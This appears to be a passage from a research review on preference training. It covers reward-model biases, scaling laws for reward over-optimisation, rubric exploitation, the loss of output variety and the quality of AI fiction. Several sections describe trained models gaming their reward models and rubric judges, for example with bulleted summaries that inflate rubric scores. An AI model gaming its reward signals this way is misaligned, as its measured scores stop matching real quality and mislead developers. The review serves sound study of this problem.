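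Fein and colleagues isolated the effect of hedging on reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. When the correct answer carried this hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. RLHF with such a reward model would encourage the model being trained to sound certain whether or not it was right.

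The method that removed the length effect helped here too. Afterwards, the reward models tended to prefer hedged answers on questions they would otherwise get wrong, and direct answers on those they got right. The strength of the correction needed adjusting for each model, though. In a related test, the full correction raised the correlation between stated confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 in another. Applying half the correction instead raised the second model's correlation to 0.33.

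### Over-optimisation

The harder a developer trains against a reward model, the more the reward model's errors matter. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this without paying for huge numbers of human judgements. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and used the larger model's score as the true score.

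The small models' scores kept rising. The true score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, it followed a simple formula:

true score = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

In this formula, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, *a* sets how fast the true score rises at first, and *b* sets how quickly errors offset that rise. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with *b* ln *d* in place of *bd*. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 answers per request, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

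Random errors alone would not make the true score fall. If a reward model's score were the true score plus unrelated noise, and the two followed bell curves of equal width, choosing higher-scoring answers would still bring real gains, about half as large as the scores suggested. For the true score to fall, the highest-scoring answers must include some that the reward model consistently overrates, as it did the apologies.

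Larger reward models and more data led to higher true scores. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early and gave no higher true score at a given distance from the original model, though this may depend on the experiment's settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO, which has no separate reward model, degrades similarly when the trained model moves further from the original. The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

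Developers can also train a group of reward models and combine their scores, so that an error made by only one model counts for less. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias's *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), found that such groups reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. A group can't cancel an error that all its models share. If the raters' data links length with quality, every reward model trained on it may learn to favour length.

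#### More data and reasoning judges

Aouad and colleagues studied how much the peak rises with more preference data. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true score grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that quantity by 40%, and doubling the number from there would add less than 3%. For the smallest reward model, ln *M* fitted almost as well, but it also implies steeply diminishing returns. Their theory suggests letting the trained model move further from the original only as ln *M* grows, so a developer with little data should stop sooner.

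A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily train a better model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using LitBench's pairs of Reddit stories. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which story had more votes. It reached 79% accuracy on new pairs, and they treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller judges on its labels. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and others gave only a verdict.

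The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size on a fixed set of human stories, a kind of accuracy Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy". But writing models trained with DPO on freshly written stories reached a higher peak with the verdict-only judges in seven of eight matched comparisons. After the peak, models trained by reasoning judges lost 130 Elo points on average, while those trained by verdict-only judges lost 60. In a separate test, a reasoning judge trained writing models better at 79.2% accuracy than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

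Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the writing model. The evidence against judges that reason is weaker, because the true score came from a verdict-only model of the same family, which may share the verdict-only judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge model, it preferred the stories from verdict-only training in just 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of those stories began with the same line, which suggests training had also exploited a weakness in the supposed true score.

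#### Rubrics

Models can exploit written criteria too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with a weaker judge that checked each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the models on a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the weaker judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% after 240 steps and then declined. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Many rubrics repeated general criteria such as "well-organized", which a model can learn to satisfy by putting a bulleted summary at the top of every answer.

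Yang and colleagues randomly left out some of the criteria at each step, so that the same trick would not earn points every time. Leaving out about half reduced the fall on science questions to 16.4 points but barely changed the peak score, so a developer who stopped ordinary training at the right moment would do about as well. Finding that moment required the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much to run, and for poems it would probably require human readers.

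## Why do models trained on preferences give similar answers?

Models seem to acquire a tendency towards certain answers in pretraining, and post-training then makes them give those answers much more often. Preference training is part of the cause, but in experiments that measured each stage separately, models usually lost more variety in the earlier stage of post-training, when they were trained to imitate example answers.

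Answers can be similar in two ways. One model may write nearly the same poem about a goldfish every time someone asks for one. Different models may also write similar poems, so that switching from one company's chatbot to another's makes little difference.

### How similar are the answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar answers were within each model and between models. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They compared embeddings of the answers using cosine similarity, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. For each model and request, they averaged the similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

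Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because they come from the same company.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but those answered different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, about 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8,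 even with settings meant to increase variety. Answering the same request therefore accounts for much of the similarity, but not all of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the best-known example, in which Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time and described two clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, so the models had one favourite metaphor and many rare alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. Newer models still repeated themselves. The average similarity across those topics was 0.805 for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

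People may favour rivers too, since the comparison goes back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that most submissions came from chatbots. For *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), Davey, Adelöw and colleagues instead took 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered for a public dataset, and gave them to 23 open-weight models.

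| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between answers from different models and answers from different people, because no volunteer answered the same request 50 times. But the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which can affect measures of similarity. Davey and colleagues repeated the comparison for answers from the same model, using only the first 500 characters of each answer, and the gap barely changed. They didn't run this check on different models, so the evidence that a single model gives similar answers each time is stronger than the evidence that different models give similar answers.

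Variety can also be a sign that a model handles a language poorly. In Basque, answers from different models were less alike than the volunteers' answers. Some of the smallest models looked varied in several languages only because their text was incoherent. The gap in variety between a model and the volunteers tended to be wider in languages the model could translate into well.

### Which stage of training removes variety?

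*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B with its base model, the version before post-training. Each answered 200 questions ten times, and the study grouped the answers by wording. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the post-trained model's into 3.58. This shows that post-training as a whole made the answers much more alike in wording, but not which part of it was responsible.

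In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) isolated the effect of each training stage using Olmo 3, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each one. They generated 16 answers per request on 15 tasks and measured variety as one minus the average similarity between answers. The table shows how much each stage changed variety, as a percentage of the base model's.

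| Version | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think was trained to imitate about 2.3 million answers from just two models. Instruct started from the resulting model and was trained to imitate another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, which restored some variety. DPO then removed more than a third of Instruct's remaining variety, but little of Think's. The two versions were also trained on different preference pairs, so their imitation data may not explain the whole difference.

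RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always remove much variety. But it was trained on verifiable rewards, with no reward for creative writing, so it is weak evidence about how RLHF affects variety in poems.

For stories, the base model's 16 answers had about as much variety as seven completely different ones. For both Think and Instruct, that number fell to between two and three. A model judge still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's stories became more alike even as their vocabulary became more varied, so a measure of wording alone would not have detected the change.

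*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that preference training had a larger effect on poems. The variety of poems from Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 45% in the base model to 21% after imitation and 11% after DPO. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 on Jiang and colleagues' requests and described the effect of the later stages as modest. The two findings may be compatible, because DPO raised the poems' average similarity from 0.79 to 0.89, which looks modest but nearly halves the remaining variety.

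### Favourites from pretraining

Fortier and colleagues argue that models have favourite answers before post-training begins. They asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to continue the words "Here is a metaphor about time", and it compared time to many things, including a worm and a rubber band. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. The cheerful opening was enough to make the model write like a chatbot, although nobody had trained it to answer requests. But pretraining data now includes some chatbot conversations, so a base model may have learned some of its favourites from other models.

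They then tested whether imitation could create a new favourite metaphor. They fine-tuned the base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors on unrelated topics, plus one metaphor for each of five test topics. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite, that favourite appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers. When the added metaphor instead compared time to a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers.

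Fortier and colleagues conclude that imitation can amplify a favourite but not introduce one. Their follow-up weakens this conclusion, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for a model to learn it. A commercial training set contains far more examples, so a cliché could easily appear in it more than seven times.

### Typicality bias

Preference training can also favour common answers when they are no better than the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to typicality bias, which is raters' tendency to prefer familiar, expected text when other things are equal. They cite psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and found statements more believable when they were easy to process.

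This is separate from the sharpening that turned a 60% preference into 98% of a model's poems. There, raters preferred one kind of poem. If two poems earn exactly the same reward, the exact solution to the RLHF objective leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. Typicality bias breaks the tie by giving the more familiar poem a higher reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*true(*x*, *y*) + α ln πref(*y*|*x*)

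Here *r*true is the answer's real quality, and πref(*y*|*x*), the base model's probability of writing it, stands in for familiarity. The size of α shows how much raters favour the familiar. Putting this reward into the exact solution adds a factor of exp(α ln πref/β), which is the same as πref raised to the power α/β. The result is:

π\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ πref(*y*|*x*)^γ × exp(*r*true(*x*, *y*)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

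The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a base model has three equally good metaphors for time and uses a river 50% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 20%. The river's share rises to 66% if γ is 2 and to 92% if γ is 5.

#### How strong is the bias?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores and checked whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful. Raters generally did, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to calculate the probabilities. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be preferred than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

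In four other datasets, the chosen answer was also the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. That test did not control for quality, and in one of the datasets GPT-4 made the choices instead of people. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. If clear writing is also easier to predict, some of the apparent bias is a reasonable preference for clarity.

The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. With β at 0.1, an unconverted α of 0.57 would make γ 6.7 and raise the river's share from 50% to 97%. For answers of 100 tokens, the equivalent α is a hundred times smaller, which makes γ about 1.06 and the river's share 51%. The bias looks real, but these figures don't show that it causes most of the lost variety.

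Model judges may have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that they prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge, so a judge with more post-training would not necessarily make the problem worse.

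#### Ties that reward models break

A reward model can reduce variety by giving different scores to answers that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues tested this by having 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compare each of 500 pairs. Reward models and language models used as judges agreed less with the average rater when the answers were similar in quality or the raters disagreed about them.

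Some of that drop is unavoidable. When two answers have nearly the same average rating, the remaining difference is mostly chance, and even a perfect judge could not predict it. But a reward model still scores each answer, and with a small β, RLHF can turn an arbitrary difference in scores into a strong preference for one answer.

Without the KL penalty, even equal scores don't keep a model's answers varied, because repeating one good answer yields the same average reward as alternating between ten. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models often converge on a few of many equally good solutions.

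### Sampling settings and shared data

Language models choose each word partly at random, and lowering a setting called temperature reduces the randomness. Low temperatures make answers more alike, but they don't explain the main results. Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and excluded only the least likely words. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every version of Olmo 3, so the setting can't account for the differences between them.

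Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, but the answers stayed similar. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the human evaluations of min-p never showed that it increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

Shared training data could explain why different models resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use the same data or train on one another's outputs, but the researchers can't check this because the companies keep their data secret. Fortier and colleagues found some agreement even among base models. Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 all favoured a shadow as the metaphor for doubt and a bridge for language. For time, Llama favoured a river and the other two a thief. A direct test would be to train two models on separate data, add the same synthetic answers to both datasets,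 and measure how much more alike the models became.

### Asking for several answers at once

Much of the variety remains after post-training, and a different request can bring it out. In verbalized sampling, the method Zhang and colleagues' paper is named after, the user asks a model for several responses with the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee. A request for one joke gets the model's most typical joke, but the most typical response to a request for several is a varied set. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 US states came close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. When models were asked for one state at a time, they kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas.

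People then rated pairs of outputs from 1, very similar, to 4, very dissimilar:

| Task | One at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all the gain for jokes came from asking for several jokes. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. The method increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 on automatic measures. It also raised the variety of Tülu 3's poems after DPO from 11% to about 30%, which is two-thirds of the base model's level.

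The probabilities may be unnecessary for simpler tasks. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models to list up to 50 answers to simple questions. GPT-4o covered 90% of the possible answers with an ordinary request and 84% when it had to add probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 89% and 90%.

Generating several answers takes more time and computation, and asking for too many at once lowers their quality. Small models also tend to write worse when they produce several answers with a probability for each, while larger models lose less quality and gain more variety.

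Schaeffer and colleagues got more variety from single answers by rewording the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were good.

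Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how people use a model cannot by itself solve the problem of similar answers. However, they tested only one such change, switching off the model's written reasoning, which restored almost no variety. They did not test asking for several answers at once.

### Training for variety

Developers can also reward variety during training, so that users don't have to ask for it. DivPO changes which answers go into DPO's preference pairs. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes the chosen answer as good and rare, and the rejected one as worse and common. The model therefore learns to prefer better answers without always moving towards the most familiar one.

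*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) presents DARLING, a reinforcement learning method that gives good answers a larger reward when they differ from the model's other answers to the same request. A classifier groups the answers by meaning to identify which ones differ. The trained models kept the original model's variety and improved on tests of creative writing, instruction following and mathematics.

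*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) uses a training method that rewards a group of answers for being varied. The method puts the similarities between answers in a matrix and calculates its determinant, which grows as the answers become less alike. For two answers with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², so it is 0 for identical answers, 0.36 when their similarity is 0.8, and 1 for unrelated ones. This training substantially increased variety in stories, summaries and other tasks without lowering measured quality.

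That quality measure includes the reward score, so over-optimisation could inflate it. Over-optimisation could also inflate a measure of variety, because a model could earn the variety reward by moving the same plot to a new setting. Only readers could judge whether the stories had become more interesting.

### When similar answers are better

If nearly everyone is better off with the same answer, a model should give it consistently. A model can lose variety by making fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues checked how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, but only 38% remained on a programming test, where most of the lost variety had come from wrong programs.

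Preference training can even increase useful variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes a study by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-trained models wrote programs that looked more alike but produced a wider range of valid results, mainly because more of the programs worked. It also describes a study by Lake and colleagues in which post-trained models gave more similar answers to open questions, but each answer was longer and included several points of view. A reader who sees only one answer might learn more from an answer like this than from one by a model that gives a different view each time.

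Variety matters more when researchers use models to simulate a population. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. Using several models may not help much, because *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that "a population simulated from several models is not several populations".

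For creative work, the harm from similar answers depends on how many people use the same model. A river may be a good metaphor for one person's wedding speech, and that person will probably never see the other 49 answers. But as Davey and colleagues point out, people usually hear from many different humans while consulting the same model, so millions of speechwriters could end up using the same metaphor.

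## Can preference training produce good writing?

Preference training can produce writing that many readers like, but trained writers and general readers often like different things. The machine-written prose that did best with both groups came from another method, training a model to imitate one author's books.

### The habits of AI fiction

People who read a lot of AI fiction start to recognise its habits. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Justis Mills asked the model for a story that a leading magazine of very short fiction might accept. *AI Can't Write Good Fiction* quotes the opening, in which a woman called Clara finds her shadow "coiled beneath the kitchen table like a serpent made of smoke".

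The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist calls this kind of phrase an "eyeball kick", Allen Ginsberg's term for a flashy, attention-grabbing move. An experimental OpenAI model trained for fiction also produced such phrases, as in a story whose narrator "introduced absence and latency like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens". Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, noticed that several models kept joining the abstract to the physical. Coagulopath also complained of a small stock of images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats, and of the constant use of "not X but Y" sentences.

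Scott Alexander suggested a cause for these complaints in a May 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In his account, people with little training rated the models' stories, and the models learned a few tricks that impress such readers for the half-second before they notice that a phrase means very little. He compares this with school exams in Kenya. A Kenyan writer recalls that pupils there memorised lists of "wow words" because examiners rewarded a wide vocabulary.

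This hypothesis is plausible but unproven. Alexander says only that both models were "likely" trained by RLHF, and he doesn't compare them with a model trained on other people's choices. The habits could also come from pretraining, or from judge models that developers used in place of raters. A developer could test the idea by training copies of one model on the choices of different groups and counting the eyeball kicks in each copy's writing.

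Two studies of predictability are consistent with the complaint, but neither isolates the influence of the raters. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that professionals' stories were harder to predict, word by word, than those of every model tested. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training makes a model's stories more predictable. Phrases can be both flashy and predictable if a model keeps reusing a small stock of them.

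R1 and OpenAI's fiction model are also old now. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling tool developed with writers, lists similar complaints from earlier research, including clichés, missing subtext and moralising endings, but says newer models seem to write better. Their styles are still easy to recognise. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right laboratory for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A recognisable style isn't necessarily bad, since most admired novelists have one, but the explanations given with these answers associated Gemini with clichés and invented quotes.

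### Can models judge a story?

A reward model can't be used to train good writing unless it can distinguish good writing from bad. *LitBench* tests this with 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the better one.

Older posts have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers paired two stories only if the newer one had more votes. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with nearly equal totals. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

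These controls helped more than extra data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule reached only 65% accuracy on the test. Another, trained on about a million pairs with the timing rule but no correction for length, reached 70% and strongly favored longer stories in its scores.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research community M-A-P, instead uses only machine-written texts in its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty models each wrote five responses to every request, across 51 categories from poems to product manuals. An automatic filter removed the roughly 15% of responses with serious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, with 3 meaning creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair of responses if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one and the scores differed by at least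 one point. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

| Type of judge | Accuracy on LitBench | Accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models that give a score | 78% (best) | 47–63% |
| Reward models that name the winner | 78% (best) | Not tested |
| Reward models that reason first | 72% | 50–82% |
| General models with a prompt | 58–73% | 42–69% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because LitBench's reward models had trained on similar pairs from the same forum, while those in the other test had trained on different data.

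#### What an upvote measures

An upvote shows that a forum member saw a story and enjoyed it enough to click. LitBench reports that in a reading of 50 pairs, the winners often had a surprising twist, a joke or clever wordplay, while many losers felt dry or were hard to follow. It also cites reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and research suggesting that people vote partly for social reasons. A quiet story with no twist would probably do badly on the forum even if it were well written. The 78% is therefore a good score for predicting what this forum enjoys, but a less certain measure of the ability to recognise good writing.

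The researchers also tested whether their reward model's accuracy carried over to new stories. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the story the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The workers preferred the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time. This should have been an easy test, because it compared the top and bottom of a long ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the prompted judges on Reddit stories at 73%, did no better than chance on the new ones.

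In WritingPreferenceBench, most prompted judges were also close to chance on machine-written texts. During training, a reward model compares machine-written drafts with one another, so a judge that can tell a popular Reddit story from an unpopular one may still give little useful guidance.

#### Does reasoning help?

*Beyond Correctness* claims that reward models need to reason before they can judge creative work. It reports that models that only give a score average 52.7%, while models that reason first reach 81.8%. But only one reasoning model reached 81.8%, and only in English. The other two scored between 50% and 63%, so reasoning can't fully explain the difference. OpenAI's o3, a general model that also reasons, scored 48% in English.

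The 52.7% figure is also questionable. One of the four scoring models was built for mathematics, so there is no reason to expect it to judge poems well. Its English results are also identical to another model's in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The pairs are only loosely matched for length, since the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Some of the large swings between genres probably reflect tiny samples, since the scores of 18.2% and 81.8% on Chinese poetry match 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11.

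On LitBench, reasoning lowered accuracy, perhaps because the reward model had learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1. Raychev and colleagues used labels derived from the same votes and found that reasoning raised accuracy. The effect of reasoning seems to depend heavily on how a judge learns to reason.

All these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may judge better. But researchers still use the Reddit test. *EnGRICH* (October 2026), which trains reward models with human-written critiques, included it among seven benchmarks.

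### Learning from professional edits

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, replaces votes with the work of professional writers. Its reward models learned from 1,000 of the 1,282 edited paragraphs described earlier, and the researchers tested them on 4,729 judgements from five datasets. The best model averaged 74%, but its results varied greatly with the kind of comparison:

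| Comparison | Best edit-trained model | GPT-4o | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or machine paragraph, judged by experts | 99.8% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Machine drafts and experts' edits | 72.6% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Two human writers, judged by experts | 67.3% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers, judged by a crowd | 51.0% | 55.4% | 48.4% |

The near-perfect score in the first row may not reflect taste. A detector built to identify machine text did just as well, so a model could get every pair right by recognising which paragraph a machine wrote. The 67.3% score is better evidence of taste because people wrote both texts in each pair.

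GPT-4o's 7.5% means it chose the machine's paragraph over the human one almost every time. A developer who used it as a judge in training could have reinforced the habits of AI prose without using any human raters. That would be a different cause of the same result Alexander explains.

The reward model trained on professionals' edits predicted the crowd's votes only about as well as chance, so learning what professionals fix had taught it almost nothing about what this crowd preferred. The votes came from LMArena, where people judge a chatbot's whole answer, so they may have cared more about its usefulness than its prose. No model in the study reached 60% accuracy on these votes.

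#### Choosing the best of twenty revisions

The researchers then used the reward model to improve 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Versions of the same models, fine-tuned on the professionals' edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model scored them. Nine professional writers ranked the highest-scoring revision, a random revision and the original draft. The average ranks were 1.58, 2.09 and 2.26, where 1 is best.

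An individual writer was more likely to agree with the reward model when its scores for two versions were further apart. Agreement was 55% when the scores were within half a point of each other and 80% when they were more than three points apart.

This is fairly direct evidence that a model fitted to experts' judgements can improve prose. But the experiment used the reward model only to choose among 20 finished texts. Reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores would carry a greater risk of over-optimisation.

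The researchers also used a later version of the reward model to compare models with award-winning authors. The award winners got a median score of 8.9 out of 10, and models working from short prompts got between 4.8 and 6.6. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had added 100 paragraphs by award winners to its training data and given each a 10.

### Trained writers against models

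A better comparison is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon in which people did the judging. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading American creative writing programmes, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from the author, a description of their style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

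For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained each copy to write the excerpts from their descriptions. They left the passages that the human writers had been asked to emulate out of the training data.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. They made 10,920 judgements, half about which passage was better written and half about which was closer to the author's style. The table shows how often they chose the machine's passage:

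| Judges and question | Prompted models | Model fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

The study reports these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. If *p* is the share of choices that went to the machine, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the human writer's odds are the inverse of that. Dividing one by the other gives:

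odds ratio = (*p*/(1 − *p*))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 for style among trained writers therefore means that they chose the machine's writing 74% of the time, not 89%. The table's percentages for prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios using this formula. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, which used the same 28 writers, reports larger figures for the experts, 82.7% for human writing before fine-tuning and 62% for the machine's writing after it. These may be larger because they count the majority vote of the three experts who judged each pair.

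#### How far the reversal goes

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference on quality, but by a small margin, with a confidence interval of roughly 52% to 63%. The result for style was much clearer. General readers favoured the fine-tuned model on both quality and style.

The comparison favored the models in some ways. Each model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, while the human writers' instructions included 20 excerpts. The models and writers also received each passage's content in advance, so they didn't have to invent a plot or sustain it for 300 pages. But the models are old, so the result probably understates what 2026 models can do. According to the study, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages in a blind New York Times quiz in March 2026, and 54% preferred the AI. Participants chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical readers.

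GPT-4o had already been through preference training, yet the trained writers usually rejected its prose and that of its rivals. Fine-tuning it to imitate one author, using a few of that author's books and no preference pairs, reversed their judgement at a median cost of $81 per author. Imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more text to learn from. Perhaps the model could already write this way and fine-tuning mainly suppressed its usual style, although the experiment doesn't rule out that it learned something new from each author.

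An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages. Trained writers chose the prompted passages least often when the detector rated them most machine-like. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship, and three measures of style together accounted for about 25%. Clichés therefore explain part of these readers' dislike, but much of it remains unexplained.

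### What trained and general readers notice

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports that general readers and trained writers gave different reasons for their choices. General readers mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow. They mentioned its emotional effect without analysing how the writer had achieved it. Trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and how these served the meaning of the passage.

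General readers also agreed with one another much less than trained writers did. On a scale where 0 is chance, their agreement about the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for trained writers. The general readers' 57% preference for the machine is a reliable average over hundreds of people, but it does not describe a shared taste.

An older study of poetry shows a similar preference for writing that is easy to follow. In Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), ChatGPT 3.5 imitated ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. The researchers used the first five poems it wrote for each poet, without picking the best. The 1,634 people who guessed whether poems came from a person or a machine were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

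Another 696 people rated ten poems, five by poets and five by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's poems scored about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and each of them scored higher than every human poem. The largest difference was in rhythm. Originality was the only one of 14 qualities on which ChatGPT's poems had no clear advantage.

About 90% of the people in the guessing experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that such readers preferred the machine's poems because they were simpler, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine. Typicality bias would also favour the machine's poems, 89% of which rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the poets'.

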